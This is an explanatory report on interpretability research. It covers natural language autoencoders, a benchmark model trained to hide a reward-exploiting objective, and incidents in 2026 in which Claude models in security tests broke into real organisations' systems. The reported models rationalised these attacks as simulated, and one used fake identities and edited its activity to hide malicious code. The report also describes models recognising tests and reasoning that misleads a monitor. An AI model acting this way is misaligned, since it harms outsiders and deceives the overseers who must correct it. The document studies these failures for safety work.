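Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach on 1 December 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful. They learned more from practical tests like the one on harmful prompts described earlier. They now choose a task where success would show real progress towards safe AI, and first try the methods that take the least effort.

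The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team measured the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction. Nanda argues that the attempt to reach a near-complete understanding of models had contributed nothing to this success.

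Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has also proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text are becoming practical.

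Critics of the new approach think it gives up too much. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs by asking what they would be useful for, citing Newton and Darwin. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, points out that a tool for translating activations into text can describe reasoning that the model never did. This is hard to detect without some understanding of the mechanisms.

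Lindsey and colleagues' work on poems is a better argument for open-ended research. After a line ending in "grab it", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it had written any of the next line. They had expected the model to write each line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. In a sample of 25 poems, when they added a different planned word, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. A probe could have detected the plan, but someone would first have had to think of looking for one.

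DeepMind's researchers do not dispute this. They say some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work. They cannot rule out that more ambitious methods will succeed, and they disagree among themselves about how much effort these methods deserve. They recommend exploring for about two weeks and then checking whether the results help with a concrete task, so the disagreement is largely about how long to continue without such results.

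The most optimistic case for continuing this research is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, released in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers use autoencoders and transcoders because they believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that this belief is mostly mistaken. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% were unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

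Cammarata suggests that many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and gained others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as a single job.

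If this is right, researchers could study the original neurons and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

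However, interpretable neurons would not be enough for a complete explanation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that is easy to label on ordinary text may respond differently to an input unlike that text. Researchers would still have to work out how neurons combine and why attention moves information from one word to another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes to 95 would have been hard to find from the labels alone, because "ends in 5" and "near 92" explain the answer only to someone who knows that the model combines them.

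## A model that answered English prompts in Russian

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example from the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a user wrote a despondent message at three in the morning, with a glass of vodka at hand and their mother asleep in the next room. The message was entirely in English, but the model replied in Russian.

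Anthropic's researchers used a natural language autoencoder to trace this behaviour to faulty training data. It is one of the tools the company's interpretability team now favours for translating activations into text.

### From a glass of vodka to the training data

A natural language autoencoder takes a model's activations at one point in a text and writes a few short passages about what they represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these passages explanations, but "descriptions" is a safer word because how much they explain is disputed.

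The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so it didn't need the word that seems like the obvious cue. The descriptions also mentioned Russian at points in the message before "vodka" appeared.

The researchers then studied five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote any of it. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the autoencoder was not just naming languages at random.

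The model seemed to infer the user's native language from very slight cues. The researchers suspected that some of the fine-tuning data had trained it to do this. Suppose the data contains a question and answer in Russian, and someone translates the question into English but forgets to translate the answer. Training on many such pairs rewards a model for replying in Russian when the English shows traces of translation, such as odd word order. The model may then reply in Russian to a message with similar traces from someone who has never spoken the language. In work on image models, such traces are called a spurious cue.

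The researchers later found training pairs with exactly this fault. This is good evidence because they had predicted a specific and unusual mistake before finding it. Retraining the model without the pairs would test the root cause more directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), nevertheless states that this data caused the switching.

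### How a natural language autoencoder works

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose features people have to label, a natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which work as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activations, h, at one token and one layer. Anthropic usually chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
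2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description, z.
3. Give the reconstructor only z. It produces an estimate of the original activations, AR(z).
4. Compare the estimate with h, and adjust both copies to reduce the error.

The loss is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations and the descriptions written for them. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

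FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always output h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared error is also 0.08, and always outputting h̄ would give an average of 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

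The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, but the verbaliser has to learn by trial and error because it outputs words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts to see whether the error falls. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Exact copies of the original model have never received activations in place of a word and write nonsense about them, so the researchers began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

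The loss does not require z to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start's style also helps keep the descriptions in normal English.

The method takes a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. Covering a whole conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine.

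### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses by returning to the rhyme of "grab it" and "rabbit", which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned in advance. The autoencoder's description of Opus 4.6 at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, which they used to steer the model at the line break. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some of the other lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

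Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word more likely anywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. To avoid this problem, another experiment asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. Steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not add the word "odd" or any number, so it must have worked less directly than by making a particular answer more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

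### Looking for a hidden motive

The method succeeded in the language-switching case, but one case doesn't show how often it succeeds. To measure that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which an AI agent has to find out what is wrong with a model.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The agent won if it discovered that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them.

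Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In earlier work, sparse autoencoders had helped only if researchers trained them on the invented documents.

A rate of 15% is still low, and the advantage depended on what other tools the agent had. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The autoencoder did not help these agents. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the main comparison therefore overstates the method's benefit. That criticism is fair, but outside auditors can rarely search a company's training data, and there may be no document that reveals a real fault.

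The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through this model mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not reward models. Reward models did appear in the output of one trained on a layer just before the middle. The researchers knew from previous work to try that earlier layer, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not.

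### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text. One description of the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

As this example suggests, the general subject of a description is more reliable than its details. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for repeated themes and confirming them in some other way.

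The researchers followed this advice in the Russian case. They relied on a theme that recurred throughout the conversations, edited the prompt to test one alternative, and looked for the fault in the training data.

But these accuracy figures cover only claims that people can check against the text. Nobody knows how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model is doing with the text, which is what investigators most want to know.

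### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training objective cannot settle whether a description is right about the role of the activations. It only requires the description to give the reconstructor enough information to identify them. In their example, a description states that certain activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, need not make the reconstruction worse.

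Two experiments on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, support this argument. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims in the descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The descriptions as a whole still led to good reconstructions, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The test is not very sensitive, so 2% is a lower bound, but the reconstructor evidently relied mostly on the gist of the descriptions.

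The other experiment, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, changed the warm start. The researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were deliberately false, and trained an autoencoder from there:

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after training | Accuracy of claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing true. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor enough information. An autoencoder that described only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

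The main training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate than it had been after the warm start, when 21% of its claims were right. But the training did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the verbaliser soon stopped writing it, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

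These autoencoders were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were far more accurate even though its FVE, 0.61, was lower than that of either of these autoencoders, so FVE is a poor guide to whether to believe a description.

Researchers have also worried that the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their meaning. Dingeto found such codes in every standard run on small artificial tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in Anthropic's autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

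Šekrst and Geld's argument matters most where an independent check is hard to find. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6 showed signs that it recognised a test on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also fell when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that it could represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Either signal would weaken as the prompts became more realistic.

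### What the descriptions are good for

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how much the descriptions help with audit-like tasks. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the method.

One of their tests closely resembles the Russian case. They gave Qwen3-8B, another small open model, English essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the essay. Its activations apparently contained signs of the writer's language that it could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essays alone, so asking may be enough with stronger models.

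The descriptions were less useful for working out why a model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and tested whether the descriptions revealed which wrong answers were due to the hint. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite a study in which natural language autoencoders and similar tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone in predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. To learn whether the vodka mattered, Anthropic's researchers had to change the word and run the model again.

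Bazzani and Mossing reduced some of the faults by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers at once and, in a short final phase of training, rewarding it for true claims and penalising it for false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they had tried the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by giving vague descriptions.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns against using the method to reward a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions. The model could learn to produce such activations without behaving any better, and the descriptions would then stop being useful for audits.

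### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers have another way to turn activations into words, the Jacobian lens, which does not use a second language model to write about the first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that it measures which words a set of activations tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

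J = E [ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

J is the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change in that layer's activations on the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. Multiplying new activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words form the reading.

The result is a ranked list of words, such as "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test. The lens applies the same fixed calculation every time, so its output cannot contain an invented quotation or a story about the user. The list cannot show how ideas are related, however, and the basic form of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

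It is also unclear how well the lens works on other models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it, on two GPT-2 models, with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Both models are far smaller and older than the Claude models Anthropic studied. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, and describe an improved version of the lens that mostly discards those positions.

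### Tracing a reply back to training examples

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe how they found the mismatched training pairs. Once they suspected such pairs existed, a simple program that flagged English prompts with answers in another language would have been enough to find them. An investigator without that suspicion could start from the Russian reply and look for the training examples that made it more likely.

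Influence functions are among the most widely studied methods for this. As *Under the Influence* (2026) explains, they estimate how a model's predictions would change if someone retrained it without a given example. Actually retraining a large model once for every example would be impossible, so the method uses an approximation:

L(q, θ without z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the Russian reply, z is one of n training examples, and θ stands for the model's parameters. L(q, θ) is the model's error on the reply, which is higher when the model was less likely to write it. The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) list how steeply the errors on the reply and the example change with each parameter. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. If the result is positive, removing z would make the reply less likely, so z contributed to it.

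A model with one parameter shows how the approximation works. Suppose it predicts the same price, w, for every flat, and its training data consists of three sales at 100,000, 200,000 and 600,000 euros. With an error of ½(w − price)² for each sale, training sets w to the average price, 300,000. For the most expensive flat, the gradient is 300,000 − 600,000 = −300,000, and the curvature H is 1. The method estimates that removing this sale would change w by a third of −300,000, or −100,000, which lowers it to 200,000. Retraining on the other two sales gives 150,000.

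The estimate is poor because the removed sale was a third of the data. With 1,000 sales, the estimated change would be off by only 0.1%. A language model's training set is much larger, but the approximation has other problems with large models. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the error, which is rarely true of large networks. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it as well. They also need to compute a gradient for every training example they want to score.

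Researchers have found ways to do this for large language models, but the results are uncertain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight in training.

*Under the Influence* also points out that earlier tests on language models did not explicitly check whether the highest-scoring examples had the property that mattered. An example may score high because it shares something else with the output. For the Russian reply, the top results might be other messages about vodka or sleepless nights, with the mismatched pairs much further down.

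Methods for tracing behaviour to training data can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, and that relying on a single type of method may give an incomplete picture.

The most reliable check is still to retrain the model without the suspected examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this, or nearly eight months on a single chip. A company could check a fault like the Russian replies with less computation by repeating only the fine-tuning stage, where the mismatched pairs were introduced.

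## Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected. Anthropic first said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

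### What the models did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic began looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

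| Model | What it did | How it described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a real company's user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company |
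| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |

None of the prompts told the models which systems were off limits. Three of the models had problems with their assigned targets. Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden information and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times.

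### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It reasoned that the models had been told they had no internet access, and that such exercises often contain realistic details, so those details did not clearly show that a target was real. The company also said that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

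One detail in the July report did not fit this explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and the date was in 2026, although the certificates and the date were genuine.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm). If the models had simply been misinformed, accurate instructions and a sealed test environment would be enough, but a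 model that interprets evidence selectively could cause harm even with accurate instructions.

### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's researchers first checked whether Mythos 5's chain of thought treated the results of its actions as real or simulated. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed the model's package, it described them as scripted actors. It did not address the question for 27% of the results, and it clearly identified only three, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It also noted five times that the model's next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but never while the model was considering a harmful action.

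These figures fit both explanations, because a model that believed it was in a simulation could write the same text as one making excuses. A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed.

A model's written reasoning can mislead other AI systems too. Anthropic tested a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. Removing it would not work in every case, though, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

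### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

The researchers then showed each result from the Mythos 5 run, without the preceding context, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the result looked real or simulated. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the same test, copies of the research model judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

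So Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the fresh copies answered a direct question and had not read the prompt stating that there was no internet access. Anyone who had read it would have had some reason to discount signs of a real network. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here the odds are for the internet being real, and each r is the probability of seeing a sign on the real internet divided by its probability in a simulation. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 1 to 99, and each sign is three times as likely on the real internet (both figures are invented). After one sign the odds are 3 to 99, so "simulated" is still by far the better guess. After five independent signs the odds are 243 to 99, a 71% chance that the internet is real. A model could therefore reasonably dismiss the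 first few signs, but it should increasingly doubt that it is in a simulation as they accumulate.

### Asking follow-up questions

Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the test went on. The researchers cut off its transcript at many points, inserted a question about this possibility, and recorded the answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

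Biased reasoning may explain only part of the decline. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's earlier work in a process called compaction. The rate fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the answers also depended on what the summaries kept.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took this back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also acknowledged harm more often (27%, compared with 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

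The main weakness of follow-up questions is that their wording affects the answers. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had no such permission. It may never have considered the matter, or the second question may have given away the expected answer. The research model always admitted at least some bias when the researchers described its one-sided treatment of the evidence and asked if that was biased. However, Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own run, so leading questions do not always produce an admission.

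### Rerunning from a chosen point

Questions can reveal what a model says about its situation, but not whether this affects what it does. To test that, the researchers used resampling, which applies the logic of the prompt ablations described for Grok to the middle of a long task:

1. Choose a point shortly before the action of interest.
2. Edit what the model has just seen, or add a new message.
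3. Let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another model imitates the responses of outside systems.
4. Compare how often the model takes the action with and without the edit.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed everything was simulated, weakening this belief should have made it attack less often. The researchers tried this at the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time whether the added evidence pointed to a real network, pointed to a simulation or was absent. In the notation for interventions,

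p(attack | do(real evidence)) ≈ p(attack | do(fake evidence)) ≈ 0.45

This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The model's beliefs still mattered, because a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs. Mythos 5 was evidently reckless, since it stopped only when it was nearly certain that it would harm outsiders.

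The researchers also inserted a message from the user stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect faded within a few turns:

| Model's turns since the message | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started down it, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model runs. This is also a reason to treat the reruns with caution, because each one keeps everything the model did before the chosen point, and some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of those earlier steps. The edits may also look artificial to the model, and the researchers used other language models to classify most of the results. Grading errors are less of a problem when comparing edited and unedited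 runs, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both.

### Looking for unspoken doubts

The researchers also searched Mythos 5's activations for doubts it had not written down. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, and a template lens, which measures how closely activations resemble the average activations just before a given word.

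In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 had autoencoder descriptions indicating that something was real, a possibility not mentioned in the surrounding text.

Other descriptions seemed to show the model rationalising. When the model answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, the autoencoders repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers. Anthropic points out that the phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have continued afterwards. Because these autoencoders also invent details, the company treats the evidence as weak. This evidence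 alone would not have justified withdrawing the July explanation.

### Three models with different faults

Opus 4.7 wrote that the website and its users were real rather than simulated, but it recklessly assumed, without ever checking, that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, it accessed the real site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference (67%), as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. Opus 4.7 usually respected a clear refusal. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that access was limited to reading. A firm message from the user reduced it to zero.

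The research model considered more carefully whether the internet was real. It wrote roughly 50,000 tokens on the question and ran tests, but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When the researchers replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. When it was given an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The lack of such an option may therefore have contributed to the incident.

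In July, Anthropic had presented this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but reruns made it look more like luck. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But a model that has found one excuse to continue may keep using it indefinitely. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it always stopped, so its written conclusion affected its behaviour.

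Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. It made almost no attempt to test its conclusion, and doubts did not change what it did. But Anthropic found no sign that a model in any of the incidents had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide evidence. The company considers the incidents more severe cases of faults it had already seen. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had described price fixing as unethical and then justified doing it.

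### The search for a cause in training

The mistaken internet connection was a root cause of all four incidents, since none would have happened in a sealed environment. Anthropic also investigated why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, but did not find a single cause.

The researchers looked for biased reasoning in the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of attempts early in this stage and 2.0% late in it. If training had been rewarding these habits, they should have become more common. Most often, in 42% of the flagged attempts, the model argued that it could break a rule because the tests would not check it. Only 0.5% used the excuse that a situation was not real.

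Some tasks may still have taught Mythos 5 the harmful habit of assuming that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In a few computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, it guessed passwords or entered made-up information and justified this by saying, correctly, that the website was simulated. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn this habit in training.

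Anthropic had also left out some training that might have helped. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on a few tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it more useful and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now considers this decision a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training from a midpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

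This is good evidence for a remedy, but the bias was already present at the midpoint, so the experiment does not show where it came from. Biased reasoning also cannot fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, because Opus 4.6 scored worse for bias but took severely harmful actions much less often in Anthropic's simulations of the incidents.

### Whether simulations predict real conduct

Those simulations started from scratch and gave each model an exercise it could solve only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The figure was 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 21% for Opus 4.6.

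In every harmful run, the model wrote that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. This looks like the excuse from the original incident, except that here the environment really was simulated. The researchers cannot easily tell whether a model is making excuses or has correctly noticed a clumsy simulation. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the tests tries to provoke bad behaviour.

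A low rate is not fully reassuring either, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately connected its test to the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

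In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that Claude had not concealed anything therefore does not apply to this incident.

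*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this case for UK AISI. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 received after a compaction, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually answered after about four edits that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

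Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When asked the simpler question of whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model's answers about right and wrong poorly predict what it will do during such tasks.

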